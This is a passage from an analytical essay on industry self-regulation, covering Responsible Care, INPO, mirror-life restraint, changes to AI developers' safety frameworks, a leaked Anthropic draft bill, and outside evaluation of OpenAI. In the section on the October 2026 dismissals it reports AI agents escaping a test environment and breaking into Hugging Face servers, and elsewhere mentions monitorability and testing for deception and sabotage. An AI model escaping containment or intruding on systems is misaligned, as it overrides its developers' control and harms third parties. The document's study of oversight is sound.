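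King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that members agreed to follow more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning, but the programme set no targets for results. A company had to reduce its waste continually, for instance, but could decide by how much. Companies assessed their own progress. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

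The programme could still work if executives embarrassed colleagues whose plants performed badly, engineers shared good methods, or a new sense of responsibility spread through the industry. But a company could also join to benefit from the programme's good name while doing little. King and Lenox tested which effect was stronger.

They used a federal inventory of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. This let them judge whether each plant was cleaner or dirtier than similar ones, and whether it was improving.

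Companies in the programme tended to be dirtier than their peers when it began, and they did not improve faster afterwards. In some statistical models they improved significantly more slowly, but this difference disappeared in models that compared each company with its own record. The safest conclusion is only that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement.

Responsible Care would have looked like a success without the comparison with non-members, because toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

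The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier. The programme may also have put pressure on non-members, in which case comparing the two groups would hide part of its benefit. And the emissions figures did not measure whether members had become better at preventing accidents.

American nuclear operators had a tougher system. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who concluded that INPO greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and they competed less. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO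 twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer added financial pressure by requiring plants to belong to INPO and considering its ratings when setting premiums.

The evidence for INPO is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. INPO's effect is hard to isolate because every American nuclear operator belonged, so there were no non-members to compare, and because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Rees's conclusion rests on a detailed case study, which can show how inspectors put pressure on a plant but not how many accidents they prevented.

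King and Lenox suspected that Responsible Care needed a well-informed outsider with the power to impose penalties. The programme partly tested this idea from 2005, when it began requiring members to obtain certification from an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change, between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

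These studies cannot rule out a small benefit, which would be hard to detect because serious accidents are rare. But they suggest that an outside auditor is not enough. The auditors could check whether a company had the required management system, but that did not show whether it polluted less, and a company that failed faced nothing like an NRC shutdown. King later concluded that successful programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*.

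The chemical industry still cites Responsible Care's results. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 per cent reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities. It gives no figures for companies outside the programme. A before-and-after comparison with the same flaw would have made the programme look better than it was in the 1990s.

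### Scientists who stopped themselves

Researchers sometimes accept a risk framing before anyone forces them to, as happened recently with *mirror life*. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use almost only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but if someone did, immune systems might fail to detect it, because they recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules.

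In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had worked towards making one, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up the goal. *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (Esvelt, 2025) quotes their technical report, which said they could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would act "as an invasive species across many ecosystems" and cause deadly infections in many plants and animals, including people. Esvelt, one of the 38, listed his part in the warning under "personal history/bias".

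The group was broader than the one that met at Asilomar. It included immunologists and ecologists as well as synthetic biologists, so not everyone describing the danger would have to give something up. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a persistent critic of his own field, called it "a good example where scientists behaved responsibly" in *Crossing the line* (2024), and contrasted it with how virologists had defended their flu experiments.

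The contrast is a little unfair to the virologists, because the mirror-life researchers had much less to give up. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. No company sold a product that depended on one, and few laboratories were trying to make one. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules without creating a living cell, and these are useful in drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The warning explicitly exempted that work. The 2014 pause in virology interrupted projects that already had staff and grants.

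Disagreement grew when the discussion moved closer to work that people were doing. At meetings in Paris in June 2025 and Manchester that September, scientists debated how far short of a living cell research should stop. One difficult case was the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins. It could help chemists make drugs, but it would also be a step towards a mirror organism. Some chemists who make mirror molecules objected to limits that would cover their research.

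So far the evidence is mainly scientists' statements and a few cases of scientists changing their plans. It is too early to know whether the restraint will last, and nobody can tell how many laboratories would otherwise have tried to build a mirror cell. The US government's July 2026 policy added some outside pressure by barring federal money for creating mirror organisms, but a privately funded laboratory could still try to create them.

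## How do AI developers treat the dangers they themselves announce?

The scientists who warned against mirror life had little to give up, but the heads of the leading AI companies have issued warnings at least as grave about a technology they continue to build. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies are *frontier AI developers*, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

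Critics of AI developers can quote the companies' own chief executives on the dangers, whereas critics of the bird flu experiments spent years arguing with virologists about how large the danger was. The dispute in AI is about who decides how to respond to these warnings, and so far the companies have mostly decided for themselves. They do it through *safety frameworks*, published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California, New York and the EU have begun to require such documents. Most frameworks rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards.

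### Researchers who don't share the alarm

Many AI researchers think the talk of catastrophe is a distraction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that University College London ran in the summer of 2024. The team invited almost 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 per cent named existential risk. More named malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent), the loss of jobs (7 per cent) or hype (5 per cent). 87 per cent of the researchers said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or were about equal to them, compared with 57 per cent in a separate survey of the British public.

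O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology, and that a few powerful people have dominated the public debate. The best-known earlier survey, from 2023, asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this question treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other concerns. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

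The two surveys conflict less than the quarrel suggests. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent can still worry most about fraud, and respondents to the London survey could name only one worry. So the 3 per cent figure doesn't mean that the other 97 per cent reject the warning. Some of them may have had a catastrophe in mind when they wrote about malicious use, or about alignment and control, which another 4 per cent named. The 2023 survey had the opposite fault, because it collected estimates from people who may never have thought about the subject. Fewer than one in twelve of the researchers invited to the London survey completed it, and their answers predate two years of rapid progress.

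The London results show that most researchers who replied did not share the chief executives' priorities, though neither survey can establish how dangerous AI is. They also show the reverse of the pattern in virology, where outsiders pressed a risk framing on the field. In AI, the companies promote the framing, and many of the academics who resist it suspect that it gives those companies too much influence.

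### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and the framework was in its ninth version by July 2026. Anthropic (2023) based its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level set out the precautions required for a given degree of dangerous ability. The company promised to stop training a model if it came close to the next level before the precautions were ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy.

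The table compares that first version with the 2025 and 2026 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained system.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready | Pause training; lock down the weights if the model has already passed the next level | Use temporary measures that give equal assurance; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of equally capable models until security is good enough | Keep or improve existing protections and publish an assessment of the risk; delay is promised only in certain competitive situations |
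| Rivals are less careful | No excuse; loosening only in an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments | The company may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | The company sets out what the whole industry should do, but won't commit to doing it alone |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | The same | The same |

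The second row changed most. A footnote in the 2023 policy said that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The 2026 policy says that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could take over its own AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions, and wait if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor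 is careless, which is the situation the company rewrote the policy to prepare for. In other cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

### Adjusting the thresholds

Anthropic also made less conspicuous changes to its definitions, as happened with the rules for gain-of-function research. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the security standard for the third safety level. The standard no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insider, whereas the old wording had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. That same month, Anthropic applied the standard to one of its models for the first time. It argues that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that theft by an employee would add little to that danger. The argument is reasonable, but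 the timing invites suspicion, because outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic relaxed the standard for this reason or because it was about to have to meet it.

Another threshold covered AI that could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. In the July version, a model reaches the threshold for automated research only if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that adding an earlier threshold might be sensible. Part of the old requirement survived, since the policy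 has a separate threshold for models that might sabotage the work they are trusted with, and Anthropic had already published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic has also admitted to small lapses. In the first year of its safety policy, it finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy allowed six months. Because Anthropic sets its own rules, it could conveniently extend a deadline it had missed, although three days hardly matter and the company says that rushing made the tests worse.

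Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months and disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are equally risky. The chief executive and a designated officer normally decide whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the risk from rivals, the board and the Trust must also approve it. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review.

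### The company's reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds were ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge while slower studies gave unclear results. Second, politicians had lost interest in safety. Third, some safeguards for future models looked impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found the highest grade of security, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible". The company says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

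Competition was also a reason Anthropic eased its safety restrictions. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

The political reason was soon out of date. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" in the American debate after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock says the shift was most noticeable among senior Trump administration officials. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July without restoring its promise to pause, but its other two reasons still applied.

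The AI commentator Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some decided that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. In a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the change. He points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. One reader replied under the LessWrong copy of the essay that employees had privately said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

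Karnofsky is right about the text, at least after the first version. Every version let the board make changes, and by 2025 a footnote allowed lower safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. But the 2023 document mentioned loosening only for something like a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2026 policy says the situation it responds to "has not yet arisen". The rules allowed the board to make this change, but it abandoned the commitment the company had singled out when promoting the policy, and did so for a much weaker reason than the original text had led readers to expect.

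*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, takes a middle view. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and notes that the new reports still depend largely on what the company says about itself.

The other large developers had left themselves a similar way out before Anthropic's rewrite. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches "High" capability, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical". OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions, with advice from an internal group. The company may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided that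 it says so publicly and remains more protective than that developer. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind could generally release a model that had reached a threshold, called a critical capability level, only after a governance body had approved the safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. The company also said that its adherence to the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. In September 2025 it extended safety case reviews to some large internal deployments.

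The two frameworks also differ in what they test for. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Each company was free to decide this for itself, though one of them may be wrong about the danger.

### Does building dangerous AI protect anyone?

The developers respond that they do more good by building advanced AI than by leaving it to others. Virologists made a similar case for altering dangerous viruses.

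One argument for building frontier models is that safety research needs them, because some dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable systems. Such research has produced useful tools, such as the classifiers Anthropic developed to meet its own standard. These programs screen users' requests and a model's answers for help with weapons, and some other companies have introduced similar ones. But classifiers mostly protect people from what the models themselves can do, and a developer can give outside researchers access to study a model without training a more powerful one.

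The better form of the argument is that a careful company at the frontier finds the dangers before others run into them. This works only if the company studies each model before moving on to the next. Anthropic's experience is discouraging. It supported an extensive laboratory trial of how much its models could help people with dangerous biology, and says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

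Developers also argue that a careful developer is better than a careless one, which is hard to deny if both will exist anyway. There is some evidence that a careful developer influences others for the better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, though they might have done so regardless. But any developer can claim to be the careful one. The argument also assumes that the careful company will stay careful under pressure and won't make the others hurry. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework counts against the first assumption, because the company withdrew its main promise in response to competition.

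The argument that rivals would go ahead anyway is the most important of the three, since the 2026 policy is based on it. Its strength depends on the kind of danger. If one company already sells a model that will help anyone make a weapon, a second such model adds fairly little danger. But if the danger is that a developer will lose control of its own system, each additional developer adds a separate chance of disaster.

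Suppose, with invented numbers, that four companies each have a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The total risk is

1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11.5 per cent

If one company stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to

1 − 0.97³ ≈ 8.7 per cent

so the company that stops has removed about a quarter of the danger. It can't call its share negligible just because the others carry on. But suppose its departure makes the remaining three more reckless, and raises the risk from each to 4 per cent. The total is then

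1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5 per cent

and stopping has achieved nothing. The case for staying therefore depends on how much a company improves its rivals' behaviour, about which the developers have offered little evidence beyond the spread of frameworks and classifiers. If its presence makes the others race harder, the calculation turns against it.

Governments use the same argument about other countries. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) quotes submissions that AI companies made to the US government that year. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition that policy decisions would settle. Abiri replies that giving up lasting safety rules for a lead in AI would be a bad trade, because the lead doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent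 in thirteen months.

The reply is effective against anyone who promises a permanent lead, but less so against a company's fear of pausing. If leads disappear within months, a company that stops for six months will fall behind. Abiri also argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation, but much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules, and those findings may not tell us much about AI.

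The argument about rivals, if taken seriously, supports rules that bind everyone. Anthropic agrees, writing in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. One way to test whether a company means this is to look at what it asks lawmakers for.

### Influence over the rules

Researchers have only begun to measure how much AI companies shape regulation. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy and counted how many mentioned each channel of influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 the capture of academic research, and 9 the management of information. Seven mentioned the companies' social status, which is close to Kwak's cultural capture, and seven mentioned the media. The experts feared that the result would be no regulation,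 weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The counts show what the experts worried about but not whether any channel changed a rule, so they fall well short of the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss set.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use safety work itself to fend off regulation, because technical claims about evaluations and alignment draw officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. This resembles Asilomar, where the scientists offered containment as the solution and kept control of the rules. Their argument is about how companies could influence regulation, and a company might develop the same safety methods for good reasons. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the company supports binding rules based on its own methods or cites those methods as a reason to have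 no rules.

Better data exist on one narrow channel, public comments to government. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, as Wagner described in pollution rules, business comments should have contained the most such material. For their length, they contained less than other comments. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

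This is useful evidence against the simplest account of information capture in AI, but it has limits. Tran and colleagues counted citations, and an officer of a large company may not need citations to be heard. They excluded more than 10,000 submissions, most of them from individuals, as too short to be substantive. They also make no claim about influence in private meetings, where the most revealing case of 2026 took place.

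### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had given to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the models, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The bill would also override some state laws.

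Safety advocates objected strongly. The journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote that Anthropic’s draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had proposed. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic’s bill might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now, and that passing it could prevent stronger laws later. According to Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, a company long seen as the safety-minded laboratory was on the defensive.

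Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. He said the draft translated those proposals into legislation, was shared with a small number of congressional offices, and did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Some of the company's ideas, he said, were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defence and rejects it, arguing that everyone understands a circulated bill is an opening request and not an ideal, and that this one suggested Anthropic would settle for too little.

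Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft after safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

The draft's standard for blocking a model is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own policy. In February the company said that it could no longer argue strongly that its models' biological risks were low, but that the evidence didn't strongly show they were high either. Under the draft, the government would have had to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and with evidence like that it would usually lose. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry instead put the burden on the developer to argue strongly that its model is safe. The FRONTIER Act, which was already in Congress, would have required more than the draft by Hashim's account,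 though a lobbyist might reasonably say that no such law could pass.

The episode shows how dependence on industry can begin. Legislators wanted a text, the company had the expertise to write one, and the public saw the draft only because somebody leaked it. A study of public comments would have missed the exchange. The episode doesn't prove capture, because the draft never became law and its critics found out in time to object.

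### What money changes

AI developers are much like the research fields, in that the people who do the work also define the dangerous cases, estimate the benefits, and revise the rules when those rules become inconvenient. They are often sincere, and sometimes right that an outsider has misunderstood the technology.

NIH could refuse to pay for a virologist's experiment, and its infectious disease institute did so twice under the P3CO framework. A frontier AI developer raises its money from customers and investors, who generally want the next model sooner. A virologist who accepts a pause may lose a grant and two years, while a company that pauses may lose its customers and best staff to a competitor that did not, and with them the position that was supposed to let it do good. This makes the company's fear of stopping alone more reasonable than a virologist's, but it also makes its judgement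 about whether to stop less trustworthy.

Commercial interest can even encourage warnings, and probably does to some extent, but it doesn't explain the events of 2026 well. Saying that a product could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and Stigler would expect large firms to welcome rules that smaller ones can't afford. But a company that wanted to burden its competitors would have asked Congress for strict and expensive rules, and Anthropic's critics were angry because its draft asked for so little. The draft looks more like the work of a company that believes its own warnings but would still prefer that nobody else could easily stop it.

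## Who checks AI developers, and on whom do the checkers depend?

In 2026 a frontier AI developer could expect scrutiny from its own safety staff, its directors, invited outsiders, government laboratories and anyone with a paid account. Very few of them could stop a release, and those that could relied on the developer for most of their information. The table includes *third-party evaluators*, which are organisations outside a developer that test its models or examine its safety practices.

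| Who checks | What they can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety staff | Test models before release and advise managers | Their jobs, budgets, data and permission to publish |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Delay a release; hear complaints from outside assessors | Most of the information it receives |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect directors; approve certain risky decisions; demand an outside review | Most of the information it receives |
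| Third-party evaluators, such as METR | Investigate and publish findings | Access to unreleased models, the length of the work and often redactions |
| Government testers in Britain and the United States | Test models with public money and their own staff | Access to unreleased models, where no law requires it |
| Testers of products already on sale, such as Gray Swan | Publish comparisons without asking permission | Accounts and terms of use |

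### Staff and directors

A developer's safety staff usually see problems first, because they work with models long before release, but they also have the least protection. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as head of Preparedness, its catastrophic risk team, in July 2024 without announcing it. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later left the team, and a spokesperson said that several teams now shared its work. Spreading the work may have been sensible, but it left outsiders with no obvious person to hold responsible.

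The company also decides what its researchers may publish. In 2025 at least two employees left OpenAI amid accusations that it had censored its own economic research to play down AI's harmful effects, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

Directors have more power. In September 2024 OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's members now sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a role in the company's safety policy and also a say in who runs it. As Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, the Trust would eventually elect most of the directors, and the trustees would choose their own successors. A large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's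 powers without the trustees' consent.

Both bodies have to judge a model largely from what managers and staff tell them, so it matters whether staff feel free to speak.

### The October 2026 dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's programme on safety cases.

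On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes the company's first explanation, that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI later said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not connect this to METR or Hugging Face. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

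The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They deny being the source of a September news article about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor, and say the leak damaged their own work.

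Each also gave a separate explanation. Korbak said the company told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

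Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models *monitorable*, meaning that people can still catch a model's bad intentions, for example by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

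When the dispute became public, OpenAI did not say which messages or documents it objected to, which rules it thought each person had broken, or what its investigators had found. Outsiders could not compare what Korbak sent METR with the policy in force at the time. The letter also mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which the three say nobody at the company ever raised with them.

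Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing what he honestly thinks an investigation needs. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". That supports their complaint about unclear rules and fits poorly with the company's description of its policies as clear. If the policies were still being developed, a reasonable manager could also have thought that Korbak had gone too far. Wang's case is different because a dispute over an executive's inbox may have nothing to do with safety.

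OpenAI has a fair reason not to publish sensitive messages. But it investigated its own employees and announced the result without releasing the evidence, so its finding is no more likely to persuade doubters than the Atomic Energy Commission's was in the Gofman and Tamplin case.

A similar dispute had arisen in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports Aschenbrenner's account that he had shared a memo about poor security with the board, and that the company told him he would have kept his job if he hadn't. More than a week later, OpenAI had not answered these claims. Two disputed cases don't establish a policy of retaliation, but they may discourage employees from speaking up, because employees can see what happened to their colleagues but not the evidence that supposedly justified it. The three researchers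 say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, though they are not neutral witnesses.

### Evaluators by invitation

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but this did not happen. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed METR as one of four organisations that would work inside the company, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

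On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce's access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) states that it is "not comparable" to what Altman described. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to give them further access, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused.

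The most serious restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A developer's strongest model is often one it hasn't released, so the public may learn the least about the most important systems. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, which is a safeguard if its members act on them.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the company's controls. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it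 or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may disclose that refusal.

That last right is worth having because it lets readers know that something is missing, though they still can't tell whether the missing part was trivial.

Conversations with staff have other limits. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages, and that employees help an evaluator find blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to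 other employees.

The four organisations also have different relationships with OpenAI. METR can set its own priorities within one very large training run and search for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

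*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company had already published four areas for such organisations to test and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before the findings are published. Computer security researchers often accept a similar delay, since an unfixed weakness may help an attacker. But a company that chooses what evaluators test can steer them away from a subject without censoring their findings.

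Evaluators' dependence here probably comes less from payment than from wanting to be invited back and from social ties. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. An evaluator who wants to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the host, even if unpaid. The staff also know one another. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at the British government's institute. These ties help evaluators understand what they are looking at, but also create the shared social circle that Kwak thought made regulators sympathetic to banks.

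Evaluators have published unwelcome findings despite their dependence. METR's work on the Hugging Face intrusion is one example, and NPR reports that a recent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research led some people to call for new regulation. But it is much harder to know which questions evaluators have decided not to ask.

### What independence requires

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test of independence than permission to publish. It requires that evaluators can form and communicate their own judgement, run and repeat the tests, and keep doing so over time. It also distinguishes *design authority*, which is control over what to test and how to score it, from *infrastructure authority*, which is control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the tests need.

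They applied this scheme to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025. When African researchers designed an evaluation but others controlled the infrastructure, the researchers' independence was at most partial. Only two projects rated high: Sunbird AI in Uganda, which used computers paid for by a foundation grant, and a South African language project, which relied mainly on its institution's hardware.

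Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly produce the result, because they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. They also had only twelve cases, chosen because the public record described them well enough. Their more surprising evidence comes from three joint tests by the international network of government AI safety institutes, in which the institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya designed new tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 test of AI agents, but no record shows that it ran them. Canada has no documented role in running models either, so national wealth does not fully explain the difference. Either country may have preferred other work.

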